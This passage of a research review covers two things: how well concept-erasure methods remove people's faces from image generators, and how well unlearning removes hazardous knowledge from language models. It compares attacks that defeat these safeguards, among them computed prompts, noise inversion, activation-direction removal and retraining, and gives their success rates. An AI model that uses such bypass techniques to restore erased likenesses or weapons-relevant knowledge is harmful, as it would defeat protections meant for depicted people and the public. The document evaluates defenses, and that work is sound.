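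TEA applies this to every token in the prompt, because attention spreads information about a name to the words around it. In a test on nudity, when the researchers restricted the training to the tokens that expressed the concept, the success rate of one set of attack prompts rose from 1.2 to 28.3 percent.

Farashah and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the erased concept can appear:

$$R_c\le R_a+\tfrac12\,d$$

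$R_c$ is the share of images that show the person when prompts ask for that person, and $R_a$ is the same share for anchors. The number $d$ measures how well the best classifier of a given kind can separate the two sets of representations, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). If anchors produce the person in 1 percent of images and $d$ is 0.1, prompts that ask for the person can produce them in at most 6 percent.

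This guarantee covers the kind of prompt that $R_c$ averages over, such as ordinary sentences about the person. It doesn't cover computed prompts, which are token strings that a program picked because the encoder handles them badly, so the evidence for those has to come from tests.

Farashah and colleagues ran such a test after erasing ten celebrities together from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured UnlearnDiffAtk's success on 50 images, and Ring-A-Bell's on 250 images made from 50 computed prompts. DES, one of the methods they compared, also retrains the text encoder.

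| Method | Ring-A-Bell succeeds | UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| TEA | 0.8% | 4% |
| DES | 1.2% | 6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 6% |
| GLoCE | 14% | 38% |
| UCE | 8.4% | 76% |
| ESD | 16% | 92% |

The three methods that retrain the text encoder did far better than the others, but a test of 50 images is too small to rank the three against each other. The difference between 4 and 6 percent is one image. With two successes in 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent.

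TEA's advantage is that it does less damage to the rest of the model's output. With ten people erased using TEA, the GIPHY detector recognised 82.6 percent of images of 100 other celebrities, compared with 89.8 percent for the base model. AdvUnlearn and DES preserved fewer of these likenesses, whether they erased one person, five or ten. When prompts named the ten erased people, TEA produced a face in at least 96.8 percent of images and DES in 75.2 percent. With five people erased, AdvUnlearn produced a face in 82.8 percent of images. Some of the apparent success of AdvUnlearn and DES may therefore come from images with nobody in them.

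The 6 percent success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk against AdvUnlearn is hard to reconcile with the 52 percent that Nguyen and colleagues found. The two teams erased different people, and one erased them one at a time while the other erased ten together, which may do more general damage to the faces the model generates. Neither team had developed AdvUnlearn, and both were comparing it with a method of their own. How well AdvUnlearn protects identities will remain uncertain until someone repeats the test with the same people and settings.

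Farashah and colleagues did not try Concept Inversion on the ten celebrities, although other studies suggest it is the harder test for this kind of method. *BARRIER* (2026) reports that after AdvUnlearn erased nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 3.4 percent of cases and Concept Inversion in 66.3 percent. *VisualErase* reports corresponding rates of 2 and 44 percent for Van Gogh's style. TEA might do better because it doesn't train against a particular word search, but the published results don't show whether it does.

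A more basic limitation is that anyone who has the model can restore the base version by replacing the retrained encoder with the original one, because TEA leaves the denoising network unchanged. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the original encoder is public. TEA can still protect a service where users can't swap components, and it is valuable there because it withstands computed prompts without slowing down generation. It offers much less protection for a model that a company releases.

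### What hardening costs

Running attacks during training takes time. Farashah and colleagues put AdvUnlearn's training at about 15 hours, compared with 42 minutes for ESD, 90 seconds for DES and 5 seconds for TEA. According to *VisualErase*, STEREO needed half an hour on a single fast processor to erase Van Gogh's style. These times are modest for a company that erases one concept before a release, but they would matter more if it had to process removal requests every day and repeat part of the training each time.

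Damage to other pictures is a more serious drawback, but its measured size varies between studies. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, erasing a celebrity with STEREO raised the FID from 17.0 to 26.3. In *VisualErase*, it rose from 14.0 to 18.3. Nguyen and colleagues had to rebuild STEREO from its published description, which may explain part of the difference. *BARRIER* reports a rise of only 1.6 from erasing nudity.

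Chatthee and colleagues used another measure, CMMD, which also compares pictures from the erased and original models and is zero when nothing has changed. After nudity was erased, STEREO scored 139 on ordinary captions, compared with 14 for ESD, 4 for UCE and 1.4 for their own method. Apart from their own method, the methods that changed pictures more also protected better. Concept Inversion succeeded in 4 percent of cases against STEREO, 20 percent against their method, 69 percent against ESD and 79 percent against UCE.

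Scores on ordinary captions can miss damage to other people's faces, because few of the captions name a specific person. Chatthee and colleagues point out that a method can keep its general quality and still distort people who resemble the target. They call this problem unsolved and attribute it to the repair step, not the search. STEREO pushes the collected embeddings away with a loss inherited from older methods, which also pushes away features that these embeddings share with other people's names. They suggest that their own, gentler repair could follow the same search, but they haven't tested the combination.

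Hardening may also lower retention more as the list of erased people grows. When Farashah and colleagues increased the number of erased people from one to ten, TEA's retention fell from 89.7 to 82.6 percent. MACE, which lacks the protection against computed inputs, kept about 85 percent with a hundred people erased. The tests of hardened identity erasure described here cover at most ten people, far fewer than the number of public figures who might ask a company to remove them.

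There is also little evidence about newer generators. Farashah and colleagues tested TEA on Stable Diffusion 3.5 against computed prompts for nudity, and it lowered the prompts' average success rate from 42.8 to 7.5 percent. DES lowered it only to 24.9 percent, although the two had been almost equal on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack proves that an erased model can still produce the person, but when an attack fails, a different search or more effort might still succeed.

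In principle, a search over embeddings should cover everything a search over words could find. Every token has an embedding, so if no combination of embeddings could bring the person back, no prompt could either. Some results fit this. After Nguyen and colleagues erased three computed embeddings of each concept, UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches over words, succeeded in only 1.5 percent of cases, though they had not trained against it. They argue that the computed embeddings already covered the region UnlearnDiffAtk searches.

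But in practice, searches examine only a small part of the options open to them, and the wider search isn't always the stronger attack. Chatthee and colleagues tested DUO, a method that learns from pairs of acceptable and unacceptable pictures. After DUO had erased nudity, Concept Inversion, the wider search, succeeded in 1 percent of cases, while UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches over words, succeeded in 47 percent. The method proposed in *BARRIER* also did worse against UnlearnDiffAtk, which succeeded in 37.9 percent of cases, compared with 13.7 percent for Concept Inversion. Testing with Concept Inversion alone would have made both methods look much safer than they were.

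Attackers can also adapt to a defence, which is another reason for caution. In tests by Pham and colleagues, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion resisted the standard Concept Inversion search, but a search adjusted to those defences recovered the actors in more than 70 percent of images. Tests of hardened models mostly use published attacks unchanged. A low success rate is more convincing if someone who understood the defence has tried and failed to design an attack against it.

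An attack that keeps adjusting its prompt until a detector responds can also make an erased model look worse than it is, because the resulting picture sometimes fools the detector. *VisualErase* proposes a method that trains on pairs of pictures, one showing the person and the other showing the same scene with a stranger's face. For the singer mentioned above, Ring-A-Bell, Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk had success rates of 4, 4 and 8 percent against this method, or eight images in all. The researchers looked at all eight and found that none resembled her. They were judging their own method, however, so other people would need to make the comparison to be sure.

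The most useful tests use attacks the method was not trained against. AdvUnlearn often fails when the attack uses embeddings, because it trains against words. STEREO, which trains against embeddings, passes when the new attack uses words. Six text-based attacks on its erasure of the singer all had a success rate of zero. But an attack that used no text recovered her face in 94 percent of cases, and *TINA+* (2026) reports that the faces of three celebrities were recovered in the same way.

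## Is the face still stored in the erased model?

When an attack that uses no text brings back a face that STEREO had erased, either the model still contained the face or the attack supplied it. To tell which, it helps to separate three claims a developer might make about an erased model.

The weakest claim about erasure is that the name no longer works, so prompts containing it have a recognition rate close to zero. Many erasure methods achieve this. A stronger claim is that no text input produces the face, including descriptions, nonsense prompts and computed embeddings. The strongest claim is that the information is gone, so the model is no better at producing the face than a model that was never trained on images of the person. An erased model could pass every text-based test and still contain everything it learned about the face.

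### Steering away from a concept or losing it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes avoidance from removal. After avoidance, the model draws something else when given the concept's name, but other inputs can still make it draw the concept. After removal, the model is unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. Avoidance lowers $P(x\mid c)$, the probability of a picture $x$ given the name $c$, while removal also lowers $P(x)$.

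The researchers erased ten kinds of object and three artistic styles, but no people, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to see which methods do which. Two of the seven methods are new here. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, which worsens the model's noise estimates for pictures of the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

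The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object. For the unfinished pictures, the base model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the other 40.

| Method | Named | Computed embedding | Unfinished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
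| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when the prompt names the object. With other inputs, UCE and ESD-x look like avoidance and gradient ascent looks most like removal, though it also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. STEREO falls in between. It resisted computed embeddings but completed 21.2 percent of the unfinished pictures when the base model had done the first ten steps, compared with 3.2 percent after only five. The erased model may have retained something about the objects, or ten steps may have been enough for the base model to settle their shapes.

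Other tests by Lu and colleagues have the same problem. When they covered the centre of a picture and had the erased model fill it in, the classifier recognised the object in 62 to 69 percent of cases, whichever method they had used. But the cover hid only about a fifth of the picture, and the classifier was also given the rest.

Another test adds extra noise during generation instead of giving the model a picture, so that generation departs further from its usual path. This raised recognition from 3.6 to 30.7 percent for ESD-x. However, the researchers generated 24 pictures for each prompt and kept the one that best matched the concept. If each picture had a 3.6 percent chance of being recognized, at least one of 24 independent pictures would be recognized about 59 percent of the time, so the extra tries alone could explain the increase.

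### Turning a picture back into noise

*TINA+* (August 2026) describes a method of the same name that uses no text. It takes a picture of the erased person and searches for starting noise from which the erased model, given an empty prompt, will regenerate that picture.

The search uses a form of denoising that adds no fresh noise, so each starting point leads to exactly one picture. To go back a step, the program needs the noisier latent $z_t$ that would have led to the current one, $z_{t-1}$:

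$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the erased model's weights, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed numbers. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides because computing it requires the network's noise estimate for $z_t$ itself. Ordinary inversion uses the estimate for $z_{t-1}$ instead. TINA+ adjusts $z_t$ until the two sides match.

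Suppose a latent is a single number, $z_{t-1}$ is 1, $a_t$ is 0.9, $b_t$ is 0.5, and the network's estimate is always 0.4 times its input. The ordinary shortcut gives $0.9+0.5\times0.4=1.1$, but the equation's exact solution is 1.125. Denoising from 1.125 gives exactly 1, while starting from 1.1 gives about 0.98. Over many steps, such errors can add up to a different face.

The researchers tested TINA+ on twelve erasure methods: ESD, Ablating Concepts, Forget-Me-Not, UCE, MACE, SPM, RECE, AdvUnlearn, SalUn, Scissorhands, EraseDiff and STEREO. For erased people, they tested only ESD and STEREO, using two singers and an entrepreneur with 50 target pictures each. The base model had generated the targets, and the researchers kept only those in which the GIPHY detector recognised the right person. The table shows how often the detector recognised that person again after each attack.

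| Attack | ESD: singer A | ESD: entrepreneur | ESD: singer B | STEREO: singer A | STEREO: entrepreneur | STEREO: singer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 12% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompting4Debugging | 98% | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 98% | 100% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TINA+ | 96% | 98% | 94% | 94% | 46% | 64% |

TINA+ adds little against ESD, which text attacks had already defeated. Against STEREO, it was the only one of the six attacks tested that recovered anybody. It also worked on PixArt, a newer design, after the researchers had used ESD to erase parachutes from it. Prompts for a parachute then never produced one, but TINA+ recovered it in 42 of 50 cases.

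### The attacker supplies the face

These results don't prove that the face is still stored in the model, because it could have come from the picture of the person that the attacker starts with. The search can encode that picture in the starting noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the latent of a finished picture, so it has room for the whole picture.

The model may need to have learned very little about a face to reproduce it. A network that always estimates the noise as zero has learned nothing about faces, yet it would reproduce any photograph. The second term in the equation vanishes, so each backward step just multiplies the latent by $a_t$, which is slightly less than 1. The final "noise" is a faint copy of the picture, and denoising brightens it again.

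Something similar happened in practice when the researchers replaced Stable Diffusion's denoising network with one with random weights and tried to recover singer A from it. The detector recognised her in 86 percent of pictures after ordinary inversion and 88 percent after the more exact search from the first version of the attack.

The first version of *TINA+*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, called successful regeneration "definitive proof" that visual knowledge persists. By that standard, a network with random weights would also contain visual knowledge of the singer. Comparison with the random network also undermines one of the first version's results. The first version recovered Van Gogh's style from a STEREO model in 44 percent of cases, but the same search recovered it from the random network in 60 percent.

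The new version tries to exclude such false recoveries by checking the energy of each latent, which is the sum of the squares of its numbers. If someone adds random noise to a picture's latent $z_0$ in the usual way, the expected energy at step $t$ is

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\,\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

where $D$ is 16,384. A faint copy of a picture has far less energy than this, and so did the latents that the search found on the untrained network. *TINA+* therefore adds a penalty for low energy:

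$$r_t=\frac{\|z_t\|^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},\qquad \text{penalty}=\max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2$$

The variance $v_t$ measures how much the energy normally varies, so the penalty begins when the energy is ten standard deviations too low. TINA+ also skips the earliest backward steps, where the latent contains almost no noise, and adds random noise directly to the picture instead. This change alone lowered recognition on the untrained network from 88 to 60 percent. Adding the energy penalty lowered it to zero for both the singer and Van Gogh's style.

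### Does the correction go far enough?

The correction rules out the crudest false recoveries, but it does not show that the erased model still contains a particular person's face. An untrained network can't draw any face, but an erased model can still draw faces in general, so it may be able to produce a face it never learned if the starting noise supplies the details. The researchers did not test a model that had learned to draw faces but had never been trained on this person's.

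The energy check is also loose. At the noisiest step, the expected energy is about 16,384 and the standard deviation is about 181. The penalty begins only when the energy is 11 percent too low, which is about 10 standard deviations. More importantly, energy measures the size of the numbers, not their arrangement, so starting noise with exactly the right energy could still contain a pattern that encodes the picture.

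TINA+ should work on faces that weren't in the training data, since inversion would otherwise be of little use for editing photographs.

The researchers also show that the starting noises for four erased objects look alike, while the network's internal responses to them form a separate cluster for each object. The clusters fit the idea that the model still represents the objects. However, the noises lead to pictures of fish, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, and a network could respond differently to such different pictures even if it had never learned one of the four objects.

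The STEREO results suggest that the outcome depends partly on the model, since the entrepreneur's face returned less than half as often as singer A's. But STEREO also damages pictures of other things. We can't tell whether 46 percent reflects lost knowledge of the entrepreneur or general damage without knowing how well each erased model reproduces unrelated faces.

Whatever it says about storage, TINA+ is a weak practical threat, because it returns a picture that the attacker already had.

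An earlier study used a similar approach but also asked how ordinary the starting noise was. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, inverted pictures of six erased concepts, none of them a particular person, on models from nine erasure methods. They reasoned that a model that had lost a concept should need very improbable noise to draw it. For each model, they compared the noise for the erased concept with the noise for ordinary photographs:

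$$d=\frac{\text{distance of the erased concept's noise from random noise}}{\text{distance of ordinary photographs' noise from random noise}}$$

The distances compare how probable the noises are, so a score near 1 means that the erased concept needs noise about as probable as the noise an ordinary photograph needs. The highest score was only 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many scores were close to the base model's.

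They also tested whether inversion is too powerful by cutting a church picture into small squares, shuffling them, and inverting the result on a model from which churches had been erased. The model partly reproduced even this jumble, but the copy was poor and required much less probable noise. That noise scored 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church (higher means less probable). Random noise of this size should average about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90, so the intact church's score is about two standard deviations below the average and the jumble's is about seven above.

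So the probability of the noise can help identify a picture unlike anything the model has learned to generate. But a stranger's face is an ordinary picture and might pass this test as easily as a celebrity's. Rusanovsky and colleagues define memory to include any image the model can generate, "regardless of whether that image was part of the training process", so a model might "remember" someone who was not in its training data.

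### How much of a face fits into an embedding?

An attacker who uses Concept Inversion also supplies pictures of the person, but can pass much less information from them to the model. A single embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, compared with 16,384 for the starting noise. The embedding also has to produce the person from any starting noise, so it can't simply store one photograph.

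Pham and colleagues checked whether such a search could produce something the model had never learned. They ran it on the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four film characters, using the LAION-5B collection as a guide to the training data. There they found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out after the collection. The search worked much worse for the last two characters.

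A more controlled version used two small diffusion models trained on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros. The search for an embedding that produces a zero worked worse on the model trained without zeros. This is the right kind of comparison because the two models differ only in their training data.

These controls make it more likely that the faces recovered by Concept Inversion came largely from the erased models. They don't show how much did, because the researchers published example pictures from the controls but no success rates. After erasure, computed embeddings brought back two actors in about two thirds of images. Stored knowledge would explain most of the recovered likeness if a model that had never seen either actor could reach 10 percent, but much less of it if such a model could reach 50 percent.

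Some recovered embeddings also work in the base model, so they probably rely on something both models contain rather than a quirk of the erased one. Pham and colleagues also used recovered embeddings in prompts for new scenes, where the erased models did about as well as the base model. TINA+ was tested only on reproducing the target picture.

### Faces that return after training on other people

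The strongest evidence that faces remain comes from experiments that give the erased model no pictures of the missing person. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the erased models further on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. The table shows how often the GIPHY detector recognised the erased people when prompts named them. Of the methods not introduced earlier, SDD is similar to ESD, while Scissorhands and SalUn first find the weights that matter most for the target.

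| Method | After erasure | After training on other people |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The results for SDD and SalUn are weaker evidence than the others, because neither method had erased the people well in the first place. But EraseDiff had suppressed all 100, and most of the test pictures showed the right person again after the extra training. The training pictures showed ten new celebrities, so they can't have supplied those faces, which must have been in the weights all along. If the model had learned to draw one of the new celebrities for every name, the detector would have identified that celebrity instead.

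One explanation is that some methods weaken the model's response to celebrities' names in general, as ESD-x did in the tests by Li and colleagues. Training on ten celebrities could then restore that response for all celebrities, including the erased ones.

After MACE had erased ten celebrities, just 20 training steps on the 250 pictures raised recognition to 12 percent. A longer run with only 50 pictures raised it to 16 percent. These experiments did not test how quickly a model relearns a person from that person's own photographs, which would be ordinary retraining.

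Suriyakumar and colleagues also try to explain the revival with mathematics. In a simplified, linear model, they derive a lower limit on how strongly new training pushes the weights back towards the erased concept:

$$\left\|P_{\mathcal C}\nabla L\right\|\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\lambda_{\min}\big(P_{\mathcal S}P_{\mathcal C}P_{\mathcal S}\big)$$

$\nabla L$ is the gradient of the training loss, which determines the change to the weights. $P_{\mathcal C}$ picks out the directions that belong to the erased concept, $P_{\mathcal S}$ picks out those that the new training affects, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. They conclude that some revival is inevitable if the two sets of directions overlap at all. But with this definition, $\gamma$ is zero whenever the new training leaves even one direction unaffected, and the limit then guarantees only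 that the push is at least zero. The idea that faces share directions is plausible, but the experiments support it far better than this proof does.

UCE is the exception in the table. The researchers suggest that it is more durable because it directly replaces what the name produces with something general, such as "a person". Training on other people's names creates little pressure to undo that replacement. Severe damage to the model doesn't obviously explain the result, because recognition also stayed below 1 percent when the researchers erased only five or ten people.

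Yet UCE doesn't seem to remove the face, since Concept Inversion also recovered the two actors from UCE models. The two studies erased different numbers of people, but together they suggest that a block on a name can survive further training while much of the information about the person remains in the model. Failure to bring a face back through further training is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

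An erased concept can also return when the prompt asks for something else. After further training, some models from which cars had been erased occasionally drew a car when asked for an aeroplane. This happened in less than 1 percent of cases, and the researchers tested only objects.

Several common methods, then, do not remove the information. The question remains open for STEREO, because Suriyakumar and colleagues did not include it and the evidence that its erased people are still stored comes mainly from attacks that start with a picture of the face.

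### The missing comparison

A decisive test would compare the erased model with one trained on the same data without any pictures of the person. The second model provides a baseline because it has no stored face to recover. Suppose an embedding search produces the person's likeness in 60 percent of images from the erased model. If the rate for the second model is only 15 percent, the difference suggests that some knowledge of the face survived the erasure. If the rate is 60 percent for both, the search itself probably supplied the likeness.

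Relearning could be a useful test if researchers compared the same pair of models. They would train both on the person's photographs and count how many steps each needs to produce a good likeness. If the erased model needs far fewer steps, it still contained something that helped it relearn the face. Several runs would be necessary, because two models trained separately also differ by chance.

Such a test is expensive at full size because researchers would have to filter the training data thoroughly and train a generator from scratch. A smaller generator trained only on faces would be more practical. Researchers could leave a few people out of its training data, as Pham and colleagues left out the zeros, and erase the same people from a second model that had learned their faces.

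An even easier check, which needs no new generator, would be to run TINA+ on an existing STEREO model with photographs of volunteers who were never in the training data, then score the results with face verification. If TINA+ produced the volunteers' faces about as often as singer A's, her 94 percent would not be evidence that STEREO had left her face in the model.

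## What does this show about removing knowledge from models in general?

Developers of language models also sometimes want to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as facts that could help someone build a biological weapon. They call this unlearning. Afterward, the model usually stops giving the answers, just as an image generator usually stops drawing an erased person when a prompt contains the name, but the knowledge may still be in the weights. The evidence on whether it remains is better for text than for faces, because several attacks on language models recover answers that the attacker never supplied.

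### What attackers recovered in 2024

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared two unlearning methods with ordinary refusal training on Zephyr-7B, an open language model. One method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when the text concerns the unwanted topic. The other, NPO, trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. The study measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. The original model scored 64.4 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four options.

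| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Computed text placed before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Further training on ten permitted texts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing a direction from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The last attack changes no weights. It compares the average activations of the original and protected models on hazardous text, which gives a direction $r$ of length 1 at each layer. While the protected model runs, the attack removes that direction from its activations $h$:

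$$h'=h-(r\cdot h)\,r$$

This undid RMU completely. Removing a direction adds no facts about biology, and ten texts on permitted topics can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions, so those answers must have been in the weights already. An attack such as *TINA+* can't show this about a person removed from a model, because it starts with a picture of that person, which could itself supply the information.

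Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests without trying to remove knowledge, resisted the attacks about as well as the two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU. NPO resisted most of the attacks better than RMU, either because it had removed more knowledge or because the attacks were less suited to it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether an organisation was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after ordinary training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

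$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no help in predicting the other. Apart from chance variation, the unlearned weights would then have come out the same if the true answer had been different.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an experiment on Llama 3 8B. They unlearned a set of facts chosen so that knowing some of them would not help with the rest. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the other 157. When the facts came from the model's original training, accuracy on those 157 questions returned to at least 88 percent of the original model's with all three unlearning methods they used.

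The 88 percent somewhat overstates the recovery because it is a ratio of raw scores, which include correct guesses. If the original model scored 60 percent, 88 percent recovery would mean a score of about 53. The margin over guessing would then be roughly four fifths of the original.

The result was different for facts the researchers had added themselves. They taught the model the birth years of invented people in a short extra round of training, then tried to remove them with three unlearning methods. With two of the methods, accuracy after retraining stayed below 35 percent. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2 percent after the same retraining, so these two methods had removed nearly everything the test could detect. Knowledge added late seems easier to remove, and tests that use it can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

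### Has unlearning improved since then?

The best unlearning methods have improved considerably, partly because researchers now have an explanation for why earlier ones were easy to reverse. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining attack. The attack reversed only the unlearning that took place after the model's general performance had begun to fall. A drop of as little as 0.1 percent could make the unlearning fragile.

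Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace this to the directions in which a model's activations vary most. Many texts share these dominant directions, and ordinary unlearning mostly changes them. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change along direction $k$ that an attacker reverses in $T$ steps of retraining is about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

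where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1, then 50 steps reverse 99 percent of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same 50 steps reverse only 5 percent.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed MCU, which concentrates unlearning on the minor directions. They tested it alone and with CIR, which removes dominant directions from each weight update. The table shows accuracy on cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6 percent and guessing would score 25 percent. The attacker retrained the model on other questions from the unlearned set. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that makes the outputs of certain layers as different as possible from the original outputs.

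| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

With the combination, the attacker could do little better than guess, and the model's general knowledge hardly changed. Most of the gain came from CIR, and MCU helped much more in combination than alone. The gains also depend on the topic and the starting method. On the biology questions, for example, adding CIR to RMU lowered accuracy after retraining only from 49.8 to 47.6 percent.

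*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) applied a similar principle to five kinds of material, including facts about real people. After retraining, the unwanted answers were still less likely than in the original model, and the drop in their probability was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five older methods. That ratio doesn't show how much knowledge remained, since a small drop can be many times a tiny one. More reassuringly, the researchers also tried an attack designed with knowledge of their method, and it did no better than ordinary retraining.

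*RepSelect*, which may be relevant to faces, now recommends weakening each direction in proportion to its variance in the material to be kept. CARE, Upman and colleagues' method, uses almost the same formula but acts only during sampling. It would be worth testing whether applying this principle to an image generator's weights could stop erased faces from returning after training on other people.

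Retraining remains the hardest test of whether knowledge has been removed from a model. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), which combines several unlearned versions of a model, reports that retraining still recovers substantially more of the removed knowledge than attacks that use only prompts.

### Leaving the material out of training

A model can't reveal a fact it never learned, so developers can try to remove the material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the main training data. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep such documents if they were harmless.

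The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using 305 million tokens of text over 10,000 training steps. The models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, which attackers can usually undo within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly weakened safeguards added after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

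In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model then needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn medicine as well as it would have from unfiltered data, and the effect grew with model size. Filtering may therefore become more useful as models grow, but the image results give no reason to expect the same of concept erasure.

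Filtering the training data in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The main drawback is still that a removal request made after training requires training the model again. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a partial remedy in which developers steer the unwanted knowledge into a dedicated part of the network during training and then set that part to zero. This handles mislabeled documents better than filtering does, but the developer still has to choose the topic before training.

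*GLIDE* (2021) describes an early image generator whose developers filtered all pictures of people out of the training data. This prevents likenesses but makes the generator of little use for drawing people. I know of no published test in which researchers removed only selected people from a large generator's training data and then tried to recover their faces. Among the experiments on images, the nearest equivalent is Pham and colleagues' small model trained without zeros.

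Verma and colleagues' threshold of 234 photographs for politicians suggests that such a filter need not be perfect. To get below that number, a filter would have to find about 98 percent of a politician's photographs if the training data contained 10,000 of them, or 77 percent if it contained 1,000. But a model trained on 200 photographs may still learn the face faster during retraining than one trained on none, so a filter that prevents a likeness at first might give less protection against retraining.

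Filtering out one subject can also affect others. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) reports that removing pictures of children from the training data changed how models drew mothers and, in one case, led to more paintings and fewer realistic photographs of women. Removing one person should do much less damage, although removing group photographs would also remove other people from the data.

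### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to show how little a model's outputs reveal about what it contains. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical on both Korean and English text.

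Judged by its outputs, the first model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained it on Korean again, it recovered the language much faster than the English model, which had never learned it, could learn it. A third model, which started from random weights and learned only by copying the English model, was about as slow to learn Korean as the English model. The same pattern appeared with arithmetic.

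After a person is erased from an image generator, the model could likewise behave exactly like one never trained on images of that person and still keep something that makes the face easy to relearn.

The experiment also suggests a remedy. A developer can unlearn something in the ordinary way and then train a fresh student on the unlearned model's outputs. The student picks up the behaviour but gets little of the hidden knowledge. Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

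$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher $\alpha$ made the knowledge harder to recover, but repairing the model took more computation. At its strongest, the method, called UNDO, resisted retraining as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 percent as much computation as training that model and required labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

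Those figures come from small models that the researchers trained themselves. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model trained by Google, UNDO also made hazardous knowledge harder to recover, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by nearly 5 points. Other methods had a similar trade-off on Gemma. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as Gemma was originally trained on.

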